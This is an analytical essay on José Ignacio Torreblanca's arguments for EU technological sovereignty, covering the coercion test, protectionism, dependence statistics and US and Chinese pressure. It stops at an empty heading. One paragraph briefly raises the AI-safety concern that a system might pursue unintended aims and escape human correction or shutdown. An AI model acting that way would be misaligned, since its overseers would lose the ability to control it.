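# José Ignacio Torreblanca's case for European technological sovereignty

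## Who Torreblanca is and why Torreblanca treats technology as power

José Ignacio Torreblanca is a Spanish political scientist who writes about the European Union's place in the world. In recent years, most of that work has argued for technological sovereignty, roughly the EU's freedom to make decisions about technology without foreign pressure. Torreblanca argues that because Europeans rent their cloud computing, buy their most advanced chips and get their AI models from foreign companies, chiefly American ones, a foreign government can use that dependence to put pressure on European laws and politics. The case rests on the premise that technology is a source of power in international politics, just as territory, population and natural resources are.

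Torreblanca founded the Madrid office of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think-tank, and led it from 2008 to 2025. According to ECFR, he is now a distinguished policy fellow in its geoeconomics and technology programme and runs a project called "Defending the European Union from Technological Coercion". He also teaches EU politics at UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, and has written a weekly column in the newspaper El Mundo since 2018. Before that, he was opinion editor of El País. His writing reflects this mix of policy work, teaching and journalism. Most of the texts are briefs and essays meant to persuade officials, and in them he argues from particular episodes more than from systematic comparison.

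The main ones are these:

- *Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, edited by Carla Hobbs (2020), is a collection of essays on 5G, cloud computing, AI and disinformation. The English edition names only Hobbs as editor; the Spanish one, *La soberanía digital de Europa* (2020), names Hobbs and Torreblanca together.
- ECFR's *Geo-tech politics* (2021), written with Ulrike Franke, criticises the EU for seeing technology as economics and missing its effect on power.
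- ECFR's *The geopolitics of technology* (2022), with Julian Ringhof, proposes a digital diplomacy, meaning a foreign policy for technology.
- ECFR's *Control-Alt-Deliver* (2024), with Giorgos Verdi, sets out a strategy with three goals: innovation, economic security and influence abroad.
- A run of articles from 2025 and 2026 responds to the second Trump administration. *Power, Geopolitics, Sovereignty and Technology* (2026), a paper for the Spanish defence ministry's strategic studies institute, gives the premise at length.

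### The referee thesis

Torreblanca starts from an EU strength, the spread of its rules abroad through companies that want European customers, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". The political scientist Alasdair Young (2022) lays out the conditions for it in *Wrestling referees*, a conference working paper. The European market has to be too valuable to leave, the EU's rule has to be stricter than other countries' rules, regulators have to be able to enforce it, and one worldwide version of a company's product has to be cheaper than two. When all these conditions hold, a rule the EU makes for its own territory spreads abroad without any negotiation.

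The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to address illegal content and protect their users' rights. The Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from using their position to shut out competitors. The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose.

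Nearly everyone who writes about the Brussels effect cites GDPR, but Young thinks it is an unusually easy case. When the European Commission ruled against Google over biased search results, and against Microsoft over its bundled media player, neither firm changed its conduct outside Europe, because each could cheaply behave differently in the EU. Franke and Torreblanca also doubted that the EU could repeat GDPR's success, but for a political reason. GDPR came when technology was "still under the geopolitical radar", and governments have since understood what such rules can do to them.

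The slogan "Referees do not win the game" appears in the unsigned summary of Hobbs's collection, which concludes that the EU has to become a technological superpower itself. Guntram Wolff, then director of the think-tank Bruegel, had already used the line that February in Bruegel's *Europe may be the world's AI referee, but referees don't win* (2020). It did not come from Torreblanca's own chapter, which is about disinformation, as the copy issued by Telefónica (2021) shows. Torreblanca adopted the slogan in February 2021 as the title of an ECFR commentary.

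Frances Burwell, another contributor to the collection Telefónica published, counted one EU company and 12 US companies in the top 20 of Forbes's 2019 list of digital firms. European firms accounted for less than 4 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms.

Wolff sees Europe's loss as mainly economic. In his piece for Bruegel, he wrote that only 18 percent of large European companies were using AI at scale, and that those that wanted it had almost no choice but to buy abroad. Torreblanca's later argument is more interesting, and it does not depend on Europe being poor or backward. He is concerned with whether the EU can still enforce its rules. Those rules bind American firms as long as the firms want access to the European market and Washington stays out of it. Once Washington takes the firms' side, an EU with no other supplier has to consider what it might lose by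 enforcing its rules. Torreblanca thinks Europeans long assumed that they could enjoy advanced digital services without building their own industry, and that US-China rivalry has eroded this assumption.

It also leaves more room for regulation than the slogan does. Jeremy Shapiro, who introduced Hobbs's collection, called regulatory power the EU's "clearest opportunity" and warned that past attempts to create European champions had often produced white elephants. A writer for Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum on constitutional law, objects that sovereignty also means enforcing EU law against powerful foreign companies, not only building chips, clouds and models. Torreblanca now agrees, and counts enforcement among the EU's few instruments of structural power. His thesis that rules without industry are fragile survives these objections, but it is much weaker than the claim that referees lose.

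### Relative gains

Torreblanca uses the idea of securitisation to explain why Washington and Beijing care so much who makes a chip. Securitisation means treating a matter as one of national security and no longer as one of trade or welfare. In his account, governments ask how much relative power any new technology might give to others and how vulnerable it might make their own countries.

The first question changes how a government judges trade. Suppose that a sale of advanced chips would make the seller's economy 3 per cent richer and the buyer's 5 per cent richer. A government concerned with absolute gains would allow the sale because both sides profit, but one concerned with relative gains might forbid it because the buyer is a rival and would gain more, even though this would leave its own people poorer. Torreblanca finds the closest precedent in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration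 tried to keep digital technology with both civilian and military uses from the Soviet Union. He uses the same logic to explain today's American export controls, China's drive for self-sufficiency and the EU's talk of digital sovereignty.

It fits the first two better than the third. An American ban on chip exports is an attempt to hold a rival back. The EU is mostly trying to make itself harder to blackmail, which it could do without caring whether others grow faster. So the European case needs only the question about vulnerability. Franke and Torreblanca complained that the European Commission did not think in terms of power or relative gain at all. Almost all of the 21 member states with published AI policies in 2021 had left the drafting to economics or innovation ministries, and few besides France considered the balance of power. Franke and Torreblanca added that they were not asking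 the EU to become adversarial.

Young criticizes this way of thinking about rules, and lists Torreblanca's 2021 commentary among writings that treat regulation by anyone else as bad news for Europe. He argues that if Washington also curbed the market power of large technology firms, it would help the EU reach its own goal, and that only someone who values being the rule-maker for its own sake would count this as a loss.

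Torreblanca uses historical examples to argue that technology shifts power. He takes from the historian Daniel Headrick the argument that steamships, machine guns and quinine let Europeans conquer Africa at low cost. Qing China failed to adopt industrial technology and lost the Opium Wars, and he thinks the memory of that defeat still drives Chinese policy on AI and semiconductors. These examples are strong, but others are weaker. For instance, he says the First Industrial Revolution triggered the American Revolution, which began in 1776, when steam-driven industry hardly existed even in Britain.

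### Three claims of novelty

If states have always competed over technology, something has to explain why Europe should worry now. Torreblanca names three things.

One is speed. The telephone took nearly half a century to reach a million users and a century to reach 100 million, while ChatGPT, by his figures, took five days and five months. The Reuters report he cites appeared about two months after ChatGPT's launch, so ChatGPT reached 100 million users even sooner than he says. The comparison favors ChatGPT because it needed no new wires. It also measures how fast people start to use a technology, not how fast they learn to make it. That difference may be what matters for Torreblanca's argument. Digital services cross borders without ships or warehouses, so a few mainly American companies can supply many countries at once, and use spreads much faster than the ability to produce.

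Cyberspace has joined land, sea, air and space as a field of military operations, and Torreblanca includes public debate in it. He describes the hacking of the Democratic Party's servers in 2016, Russian disinformation around the Brexit referendum, and the attempted secession of Catalonia in 2017, which he regards as the most serious external threat to Spanish sovereignty in recent democratic history. In the essay that Telefónica reissued, he is more measured about how new this is. He argues that the press fed the populism of the late nineteenth century and radio served the dictatorships of the 1930s, and that digital platforms have the same effect faster and more effectively. His figures there mostly measure exposure. One study found that 0.05 per cent of users, whose behaviour suggested automation, produced at least 10 per cent of political content in Spain's 2019 European election campaign.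 This is good evidence of manipulation, but it doesn't show how many votes changed.

The claim about private companies is the strongest of the three. Governments could once take over a railway or convert a car factory to make weapons. No European government has the money, the skill or, above all, the time to replace its cloud services, advanced chip production, submarine cables or low-orbit satellites in an emergency. Franke and Torreblanca say that 97 per cent of internet traffic passes through submarine cables. In Ukraine, Microsoft, Amazon and Starlink have provided services that the army and the state depend on.

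A government that cannot replace a technology company may still be able to command it. Torreblanca himself observes that American companies must obey their government's orders first and litigate later. Private ownership therefore weakens states unequally. Washington can use American companies as an instrument, while the countries that buy from them have to worry about the US government as well as the companies.

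### AI as a weapon without a theory of deterrence

Torreblanca treats AI mainly as something the United States and China are competing for. He expects whoever masters it to write much of this century's international rules, though he concedes that it has not yet decisively changed the balance of power.

Torreblanca takes his more specific worry from Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. Deterrence works when an adversary knows roughly what weapons you have and what would follow an attack. Nuclear weapons met that condition because other states could count and verify them, and their use in 1945 had shown their effects. Governments with opposed ideologies could therefore agree on how to avoid using them. As Torreblanca relays the argument, AI does not meet the condition. Nobody is sure of its limits or effects,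 and it may be most valuable when kept hidden and used to strike first without warning. A government cannot deter anyone with a capability it has to conceal, and it cannot easily sign a treaty limiting a capability that inspectors cannot measure. Torreblanca concludes that a less stable order is a greater danger than an unequal one.

The contrast is probably overstated. Deterrence theory took years to develop after 1945, so AI may lack such a theory partly because the technology is new. The point about concealment is harder to answer, since time alone will not make a hidden capability visible.

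All of this concerns what governments might do to each other with AI. AI safety researchers often worry about a different danger, that a system will pursue aims its makers did not intend and that people will be unable to correct or stop it. Torreblanca does not discuss that possibility in the 2026 paper, where "uncontrolled escalation" means escalation between states. The AI risks that Franke and Torreblanca discuss are biased decisions, surveillance, disinformation and military use, including autonomous weapons. If the danger is losing control of AI, another well-funded developer in Europe might add to it, and the premise that AI is power gives no way to weigh that risk.

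### Does technology still spread?

Torreblanca himself raises an obvious objection to his premise. Citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he notes that the technologies of past revolutions tended to spread widely after their first phase. No state kept the steamship or electricity to itself, and efforts to contain nuclear weapons have had only partial success. If AI and advanced chips spread in the same way, Europe's current dependence is only a temporary inconvenience.

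Torreblanca replies that the present is different because the technological system is splitting. During the Cold War, he writes, both sides built comparable weapons, with much copying and espionage, but still shared essentially one technological system. Now the United States and China are each assembling a complete set of technologies, from satellites and cables to cloud computing and AI, and offering it to allies on terms that exclude the other.

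This is not a sufficient answer to Ding. If two incompatible blocs had the same abilities, the technology would still have diffused, even if the split were inconvenient for everyone else. Torreblanca himself describes China as catching up through state investment and industrial espionage, with advanced semiconductors as its main remaining weakness and a "clear path" to convergence even there. Technologies have usually spread this way. The American bloc is not self-sufficient either, since it still needs Dutch lithography machines and Chinese rare earths.

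Torreblanca's other material supports a better reply to Ding. Diffusion takes time, and Qing China shows what can happen to a country in the meantime. More important, a cloud provider can withdraw a customer's access at any time, whereas someone who bought a steam engine kept it. Knowledge of how to build data centres may spread to every country in Europe while the services Europeans use remain under foreign control. This reply follows from the point about private infrastructure, and Torreblanca would have done better to use it than to argue from the splitting of the world into blocs. It also narrows the claim, because the argument is strong for cloud services and satellite links but much weaker for software that a European firm can download and run on its own machines.

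Ding's book is mainly about how widely a country adopts a technology across its economy, which Ding thinks matters more to national power than leading the industry that invents it. If Ding is right, Europeans should worry more about Wolff's 18 percent than about the lack of a European Google. This is a further difficulty for Torreblanca, because a government that agreed with Ding would want factories and hospitals to use the best AI available, including American AI, and that would deepen the dependence he wants to reduce.

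## What technological sovereignty means and how it differs from protectionism

In *Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology* (2026), an article for a Brazilian foreign-policy journal, Torreblanca defines technological sovereignty as the EU's ability to make decisions about technology according to its own interests and values, without outsiders coercing it through its critical dependencies. He admits that people also use the term in other senses. He gives the same definition in the 2026 paper for the Spanish defence ministry's institute, where he often writes "digital" instead of "technological".

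Torreblanca adopts this definition and credits it to "European institutions", but cites no document for it. At least one institution, a European Parliament committee, has defined technological sovereignty differently. Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, a report for the Washington think-tank the Atlantic Council, quote the committee's June 2025 definition, which includes "preventing reliance on foreign actors and single service providers". That definition is much closer to protectionism because it treats reliance on foreigners as a problem in itself, whereas Torreblanca's treats it as a problem only if somebody can use it to coerce the EU.

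### The coercion test

In *Is Digital Sovereignty (Still) Possible?*, a 4liberty.eu interview for the European Liberal Forum, Torreblanca places sovereignty on a continuum between autarky (complete self-sufficiency) and full dependency. He thinks autarky is unachievable in digital technology, and that a country might not want it anyway because it would be isolating. He therefore judges a country's sovereignty by how vulnerable it is to coercion and what it could do to deter or respond to an attempt, rather than by how much of its technology it makes at home.

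By Torreblanca's test, a country that imports most of its cloud computing can be more sovereign than one that makes most of its own. Suppose one country imports 90% of its cloud computing, but from companies in several countries, and could replace any of them before anything essential stopped working. Another makes most of its own, but its tax office and army run on a single foreign supplier. The first is more sovereign because no foreign government has much to threaten it with. A country can also fail this test while owning something the whole world needs. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for advanced chip-making machines, but the Netherlands restricted its exports to China under American pressure, which Torreblanca treats as evidence of European weakness.

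This is a sensible way to define sovereignty, but it is hard to apply. Exposure to coercion is harder to measure than the number of data centres because it depends partly on what other governments intend, which changes. Torreblanca says Europeans were watching Russia and China and did not expect their closest ally to use Europe's dependence against it. That ally's change of policy increased Europe's exposure without any immediate change in Europe's servers or contracts. Torreblanca also uses the kind of figure he has just set aside when he says that Europe gets almost ninety percent of its technology from outside to show that it is nearer to dependency than to autarky.

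Officials who buy technology need measurable criteria. Under the European Commission's 2025 framework for cloud services, as Burwell and Propp describe it, public buyers grade a service against eight objectives and calculate a sovereignty score. Paredes (2026), in *La soberanía tecnológica baja a la letra pequeña*, lists criteria that include legal jurisdiction, control of data and dependence on suppliers. These are reasonable proxies for exposure, but a score for a cloud service can't measure what the EU would be able to do in return, which is half of Torreblanca's test.

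Technological sovereignty in Torreblanca's sense protects the EU against threats to withdraw technology, but not against tariffs, which require a different defence. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries with digital taxes and platform rules, and that November the US commerce secretary linked a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs to the removal of EU digital regulation. Both were trying to change European technology law using access to the American market for goods as leverage, and an EU with its own chips and clouds would have been just as exposed.

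### Strategic autonomy, interdependence and de-risking

Strategic autonomy is an older and wider idea than technological sovereignty. It began in defence policy and means the EU's capacity to act in the world without depending on others. In *Pourquoi l'UE doit passer de l'autonomie stratégique à l'interdépendance stratégique*, a commentary he wrote between July and October 2023, Torreblanca argued against making strategic autonomy the EU's guiding strategy. ECFR summarised his argument by calling it "a defensive strategy that sends the wrong message to the world".

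Torreblanca complained that the official formula of 2016, to act autonomously where necessary and with partners where possible, was vague and circular, and that the concept had since spread to food, health and minerals. He also said that some member states feared it would encourage protectionism and strengthen French and German industry at their expense. Rich countries had spent decades urging countries in the global south to open their economies, and those countries now saw them changing the rules without asking.

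Torreblanca proposed strategic interdependence instead. The EU would choose whom to depend on, deepening its ties with allies and partners and reducing them with rivals. *Strategic interdependence* (Aydıntaşbaş, Barnes-Dacey and colleagues, 2023), an ECFR brief he co-wrote with seven others, started from the same premise, that the EU will never be totally self-sufficient.

De-risking is more modest. It means accepting interdependence while finding and reducing the particular bottlenecks a rival could exploit. In ECFR's 2024 brief, Torreblanca and Verdi describe how the Commission adopted this language after "autonomy" had divided member states and alienated partners. They thought de-risking was necessary but too loose and too limited, and also wanted investment in European production and closer partnerships. They argued that strategic interdependence could increase Europe's sovereignty "without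 promoting protectionism". Torreblanca therefore treats de-risking and interdependence as ways for Europe to achieve sovereignty.

In the 2026 articles, Torreblanca treats strategic autonomy as worth having and calls technological sovereignty a necessary condition for preserving it. This is mostly a change of wording, though it looks like a reversal. In the 2023 commentary, he had already argued that interdependence would increase the autonomy of the EU and its partners. He objected to autonomy as a strategy and a slogan, but never to the EU having more of it. Political language has also changed. Chatham House's *EU leaders echo de Gaulle, saying Europe must depend on no-one* (2026) traces the current phrase to a speech that Charles de Gaulle gave as French president in 1962.

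Torreblanca's view of the United States has changed. The 2023 rule was to depend more on allies and less on rivals. He now writes that Europe is more vulnerable to the United States than to China because its ties with the Americans are deeper, and that the EU should start assessing American suppliers as a security risk. The old rule doesn't cover an ally that coerces. The shift was gradual, since the 2024 brief, published before Trump's re-election, already argued for European substitutes for American intellectual property in semiconductors. By April 2025 he had published "La hora de la independencia de Europa" ("The hour of Europe's independence"), according to UNED's list of his publications.

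Torreblanca's old complaint about strategic autonomy now applies to his own case for technological sovereignty. A policy of resisting coercion is defensive, and partners may interpret it the same way they interpreted strategic autonomy.

The free-trade case against both ideas comes from the think-tank ECIPE, although Torreblanca's own appearance there, as the guest at a January 2024 webinar, was friendly. Bauer and Margarit i Contel's *Webinar Summary* reports criticism of strategic autonomy but none of him. Two months earlier, *A Forward-Thinking Approach to Open Strategic Autonomy* (Bauer, du Roy and Sharma, 2023) had, like Torreblanca, recommended more interdependence with trusted partners, but for nearly the opposite reason. Bauer and colleagues thought politicians greatly exaggerated Europe's trade dependencies, which the data showed to be critical only in a few niches such as minerals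 and energy commodities. They also expected restrictive rules to damage member states' economies.

Torreblanca can reply that trade data show how much Europeans buy from whom, not what the seller's government could demand. A cheap e-mail contract may give a foreign government more leverage than a large import bill for furniture. This is a good reply for cloud services, but somebody who wants to restrict any import can use it too, because they can always imagine a way for a foreign government to exploit that import. Torreblanca gives no threshold for when a dependency becomes critical. Burwell and Propp offer one he could borrow, which limits restrictions to functions whose failure would have consequences across society and the economy.

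### Why Torreblanca says it is not protectionism

Protectionism shelters domestic firms from foreign competitors, usually at the expense of the domestic firms' customers. Torreblanca's proposals would certainly take business from some foreign firms, but he has four reasons not to call the proposals protectionist. Their aim is security, the EU can include partners, competition rules would open markets that a few companies now dominate, and the EU does not necessarily have to fund public enterprises to compete with private ones.

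The appeal to security is the weakest of these, since any government can call a tariff a security measure. In 2023, Torreblanca himself warned that the EU's growing use of sanctions and economic controls risked drawing it into the turn to protectionism that Trump began and Biden continued.

The argument from competition is much better. Torreblanca would require social networks to work with one another so that users could take their digital identity to a rival, just as phone companies had to let customers keep their numbers. This rule would help a newcomer from Brazil or California as much as one from Lyon. The argument has limits. Torreblanca himself thinks Europe cannot break up Google today because Washington would see it as a major act of aggression.

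He is less clear about public champions. In the interview, he wants a market in which many solutions can thrive. In the 2026 articles, he calls for massive investment and says that Europeans must accept industrial policy as a national security necessity. These positions are compatible because governments can subsidise private firms without owning them. But a subsidised private firm can be as protected as a state-owned one, so the absence of public champions is weak evidence that a policy isn't protectionist.

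EuroStack is a proposal for Europe to build its own digital layers, from chips and cables up to cloud and AI. Torreblanca dislikes the name because Brazilians, Australians, Canadians, Japanese and South Koreans may feel it shuts them out. He would still build the stack in Europe, but would present it as a "democracy stack" to which other democracies could bring their own solutions.

Technological sovereignty would differ substantially from protectionism if Korean chips and Canadian software could fill layers of the stack, but it would be marketing if only the label changed. Torreblanca's texts do not make clear which he means. The article for the Brazilian journal uses the word "Eurostack" without objection, though it also makes international partnerships one of four lines of action. The otherwise very similar paper for the Spanish defence ministry leaves out partnerships and keeps the other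 three. Since he can omit partnerships for a different readership, they are probably not yet central to the concept.

The new name has its own problem, because the United States is a democracy and its pressure worries Torreblanca most. He needs partners that cannot or will not coerce Europe, and being a democracy doesn't guarantee that.

### Preference clauses, procurement caps and the Dresden plant

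Torreblanca's definition suggests a rule for separating sovereignty measures from protectionist ones, though he does not state one himself. A sovereignty measure should admit or restrict a supplier based on whether anyone could use that supplier to coerce Europe, regardless of whether it is European or foreign. Three of the measures he discusses meet this standard to quite different degrees.

European preference clauses favour European suppliers, typically in public contracts. Torreblanca lists them among the national security tools that the EU should explore in critical sectors. He argues that the EU has already used such tools to depend less on Chinese companies, because Chinese law compels them to cooperate with the intelligence services, and that American law has a comparable reach abroad. As Torreblanca describes them, preference clauses are protectionist in form even if the motive is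 security. The legal risks he cites justify caution about American and Chinese suppliers, but a clause based on European nationality would also favour a Spanish supplier over a Japanese one. It may also miss a European firm that runs its service on American servers.

Burwell and Propp argue that ownership rules, such as those in the French cloud certification SecNumCloud, can exclude the most capable companies and even leave users less secure. They would keep such rules for rare cases and otherwise certify "trusted vendors", with stricter requirements for more sensitive work. Torreblanca could reply that certification does not free a company from its own government's authority. He cites the prosecutor at the International Criminal Court who, by his account, lost access to Microsoft e-mail because of US sanctions, which better security at Microsoft would not have prevented.

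The EU's 5G toolbox of 2020, a set of voluntary guidelines for mobile networks, could give both sides what they need. Its criteria for assessing suppliers include their closeness to a foreign government and that government's ability to put pressure on the EU. Burwell and Propp recommend similar criteria for choosing foreign partners. The criterion about pressure is nearly the same as Torreblanca's coercion test, and it does not mention nationality. If officials applied it honestly today, some American companies might fail, which Burwell and Propp presumably do not intend.

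A cap on any single supplier's share of public procurement would not favor suppliers by nationality, at least on paper, because it would apply to a German provider as much as to an American one. Torreblanca says a government should not depend on one provider for ninety percent of its needs, but he does not propose a figure for the cap. He adds that a cap would make room for European innovation to grow, which is an industrial motive alongside the security one.

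The cap, however, may not deliver much sovereignty. If it were set at 35 percent per provider, a ministry could comply by dividing its cloud contracts equally among three American companies. The ministry would be safer if one of them failed or raised its prices, but just as exposed to the US government, which all three must obey. To pass Torreblanca's own test, the cap would have to limit the share of services within reach of any one foreign government. Canadian or Japanese firms could still compete for the rest, so such a cap need not be protectionist either.

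The chip plant in Dresden is the oddest case. The Commission approved €5 billion of German state aid for it, and the main investment partner is TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Torreblanca and Verdi mention it in the 2024 brief as an investment with a trade-off, because officials in Berlin worried about the effect on German trade with China. On ownership, it is hardly protectionist, since a foreign company is a main beneficiary. But the subsidy favours production in Europe over elsewhere, and a strict free-trader would object to that.

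The subsidy for the factory in Saxony helps protect Europe against a blockade of Taiwan, which could not stop chips from leaving the plant, though the plant would still need its Taiwanese partner's knowledge. The subsidy offers much less protection against an order from Washington because, according to the brief, Europe's chip industry depends on American intellectual property. Still, it fits Torreblanca's idea of chosen interdependence better than a preference clause does, because it makes Europe safer by bringing a partner in.

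### Whose sovereignty?

Norman Lewis of the think-tank MCC Brussels rejects the vocabulary of sovereignty altogether. His Brussels Signal article *EU digital sovereignty is a grand delusion in a sharper suit* argues that no country controls every layer of technology, not even the United States or China, and that Europe should instead try to become indispensable at a few points. Lewis also cites Minitel, the online service that France ran through its state telephone monopoly in the 1980s. It succeeded until the open internet arrived, when its closed national design made it hard to adapt.

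Minitel is a fair warning against autarky, but Torreblanca does not propose it. He agrees with Lewis about the value of being indispensable, and counts ASML among the assets Europe could use as leverage. Lewis's account of ASML also supports Torreblanca's case. Lewis calls the company a model of real power, then reports that Washington has used ASML's position to restrict China. Being indispensable gave the Dutch something to bargain with, but it did not give them control over the decision to restrict China.

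Lewis's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that sovereignty belongs to states that can tax, coerce and answer to a people, and the EU is not one. Torreblanca can reply that he means an ability to decide, not a legal status, and that the EU does decide things. Its elected parliament passed the Digital Services Act by a large majority, and a foreign government then pressed Europeans to change it. This reply works for laws the EU has already made, but less well for decisions a sovereign Europe would still have to make, because the definition refers to the EU's "own interests" as though there were one set of them. Burwell and Propp report that member states still disagree about whether to seek strict autonomy or international partnerships, and it was the Dutch government, not the EU, that gave way over ASML.

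Richard Youngs, a scholar of democracy, would put citizens' control of technology before state control. A government that no foreigner can coerce may still spy on its own people. Torreblanca partly answers this concern. His definition refers to the EU's values as well as its interests, he makes the defence of democratic debate a separate task, and portable digital identities would give users some power against the platforms. But his coercion test covers only pressure from outside. By that test, a government would become more sovereign if its surveillance agency switched from renting an American company's servers to renting a European company's, even if the agency kept spying on citizens.

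## Dependence on American platforms and Chinese supply chains

To apply his coercion test, Torreblanca has to show who could put pressure on Europe and with what. He usually starts with the foreign share of the EU's digital products, services and infrastructure. In the 2024 ECFR brief, he and Verdi put it at more than 80 per cent. In the 2026 interview with 4liberty.eu, he gives the figure as "nearly ninety percent", without a source.

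### Where the 80 per cent comes from

The figure almost certainly comes from the European Commission's *Report on the state of the Digital Decade 2023* (2023), because the brief's other headline statistic appears in the same paragraph of that report. The Commission wrote that the EU relies on foreign countries for over 80 per cent of digital products, "as well as for services, infrastructures, and intellectual property". Read literally, the percentage covers only products. The Commission gave no footnote for it and did not say whether it had counted purchases by value, number or some other measure.

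Torreblanca and Verdi stretched the figure to cover services and infrastructure. The European Parliament's *MEPs’ proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* also did this, and added intellectual property. The Italian institute IAI then cited a Parliament resolution of January 2026 as its source for the figure. The figure has no published method, but it now looks well documented because so many institutions repeat it.

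Torreblanca may have rounded up when he said "nearly ninety percent". The nearest published figure is in the Commission's next sentence, which says that the United States and Europe depend on Asia for up to 75–90 per cent of chip production. That dependence is mostly on Taiwan and South Korea, neither of which worries him.

The brief's other statistic is that the EU's share of the world market for information and communications technology fell from 21.8 per cent in 2013 to 11.3 per cent in 2022. The Commission took this from the data company Statista and added that the American share rose from 26.8 to 36 per cent. These figures are good evidence of relative decline but weak evidence of dependence, because a region's share can halve while its sales hold steady if the world market doubles.

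Bauer, Pandya and du Roy (2024), in *Openness as Strength*, argue that Europe does not rely too much on foreign digital services, because in 2021 the EU exported $454 billion of telecommunications, computer and information services and imported only $228 billion. They describe those imports as American, but their chart shows that the $228 billion came from all countries, including EU members, and that only $23 billion came from the United States. The EU's surplus was $226 billion in total, $157 billion excluding trade between EU members, and $16 billion with the United States alone. The last figure is hard to reconcile with Torreblanca's statement that the Americans run a structural surplus with Europe in digital services.

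Estimates of the EU's digital trade balance depend heavily on what is counted. CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, reports a surplus of $145 billion for 2024, while the European Parliament's *European Software and Cyber Dependencies* (2025) gives an annual deficit of more than €100 billion. Google and Microsoft also run much of their foreign business from Ireland, and their sales from Dublin count as European exports, so a trade surplus is little evidence of who controls the services.

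CASSIS also publishes a Digital Dependence Index, defined in its methodology as foreign suppliers' share of a country's total demand for certain digital technologies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The index is better than the 80 per cent figure because others can check it. But it does not measure how many suppliers a country can choose from, which matters a great deal for the coercion test.

Figures for single layers are more useful here:

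- In cloud computing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 65–70 per cent of the European market, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. All three answer to one government.
- In chips, Europe accounted for only 11 per cent of world production in 2023, mostly at the less sophisticated end, by Torreblanca and Verdi's figures.
- In minerals, they report that Europe gets 71 per cent of its gallium and 45 per cent of its germanium from China. For heavy rare earths, which go into the strongest magnets, the Commission puts China's share of EU supply at practically 100 per cent.

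### China: networks, minerals and standards

A 5G supplier delivers antennas and also maintains the network's software for years, which could give the supplier, or a government that commands it, a way to spy on the network or disrupt it. In 2020 the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE held a combined 40 per cent of the market for telecoms network equipment, as Ringhof and Torreblanca noted in their 2022 ECFR brief. Yet this was one dependence that Europe could escape fairly cheaply. Franke and Torreblanca had pointed out a year earlier, also for ECFR, that Europe had two world leaders in 5G, Ericsson and Nokia, and that no American company matched them. Several governments nevertheless kept buying Chinese equipment.

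Minerals are harder to replace. Gallium and germanium go into chips, 5G equipment and military hardware. In July 2023 China announced that exports of both metals to any country would require a licence from August. The rule therefore affected Europe directly, although Torreblanca and Verdi write that China restricted exports "to Japan". Both metals are by-products of refining more common ores, so other countries could produce them, but only at a higher price and after some years.

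China extended its export controls to antimony in 2024 and banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States that December. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within two months some European car-parts makers had stopped production lines, even though China had imposed the licences in response to American tariffs. China announced broader controls in October, then suspended them for a year after a deal with Washington.

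In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, and European carmakers soon warned of shortages. In November, the Dutch government suspended the order giving it control of the company. China had used a technological dependence to make a member state change its policy, which is what Torreblanca means by coercion.

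His other two concerns about China, its influence over technical standards and its exports of surveillance technology, are slower and less direct threats. Technical standards determine how equipment from different makers works together, and they are expensive to change once an industry has built on them. Ringhof and Torreblanca report that Chinese companies made every submission on surveillance technology standards to the UN's telecoms agency between 2016 and 2019. They also count more than 60 countries that have bought Chinese surveillance technology. Of these, 36 belong to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, which gives buyers access to cheap loans. Torreblanca repeats these export figures in 2026, though they come from a 2019 study, and concedes that democracies export surveillance technology too. All this reduces the number of countries that might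 side with the EU on rules, but it doesn't let Beijing shut off technology in Europe.

### Three phases of American pressure

In *Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology*, Torreblanca divides American pressure into three phases. First, Washington pushed Europeans to drop Chinese suppliers. Mike Pompeo, secretary of state in the first Trump administration, promoted a "Clean Network" of allies that would keep Chinese companies out of their networks, apps, cloud services and cables. The Biden administration kept up the pressure and added export controls on AI, chips and quantum computing. Its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described this as a small yard with a high fence. Torreblanca objects that the yard is not small, because it contains the three most strategic technologies.

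In the second phase, Washington used Europe's dependence on American technology to contest EU rules and seek exemptions or more lenient interpretations for its companies. In the third, it has pressed Brussels to align its rules with American ones. In February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum directing his commerce and treasury secretaries to respond to what he called European extortion.

Torreblanca suggests that the first phase prepared the other two by depriving Europeans of alternatives. This is unconvincing for 5G, where the main alternatives to Huawei were the European companies Ericsson and Nokia, and for cloud computing, where Chinese companies never had much of the European market. He also gives little evidence for the second phase. The threats he describes in detail mostly concern trade and defence. ECFR's *Big tech, Donald Trump, and “techno-imperialism”*, for instance, cites J.D.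 Vance's campaign warning that the United States might stop supporting NATO if the EU regulated X, Elon Musk's social network. That warning put pressure on European technology law, but it relied on Europe's military dependence. Torreblanca relies mainly on three cases to show that technology itself can be used as leverage.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army communicates through Starlink, the satellite network of Musk's company SpaceX. Torreblanca writes that Musk ordered restrictions on Ukrainian access in September 2022 and justified them by his fear of nuclear escalation. The July 2025 Reuters investigation he cites supports the claim about the order. Citing people familiar with it, Reuters reported that Musk had told an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, and that troops lost contact. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

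Torreblanca merges two episodes. SpaceX disputes the shutdown, but Musk admits that he refused Ukraine's request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. His public justification, that he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation, was for that refusal.

Either way, a private owner made the decision, apparently without orders from Washington. This supports Torreblanca's point about private infrastructure better than his point about American coercion. A Reuters report from February 2025 is more relevant to coercion. According to Reuters, American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while they pressed Ukraine for a minerals deal. Musk denied it.

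### The prosecutor's e-mail

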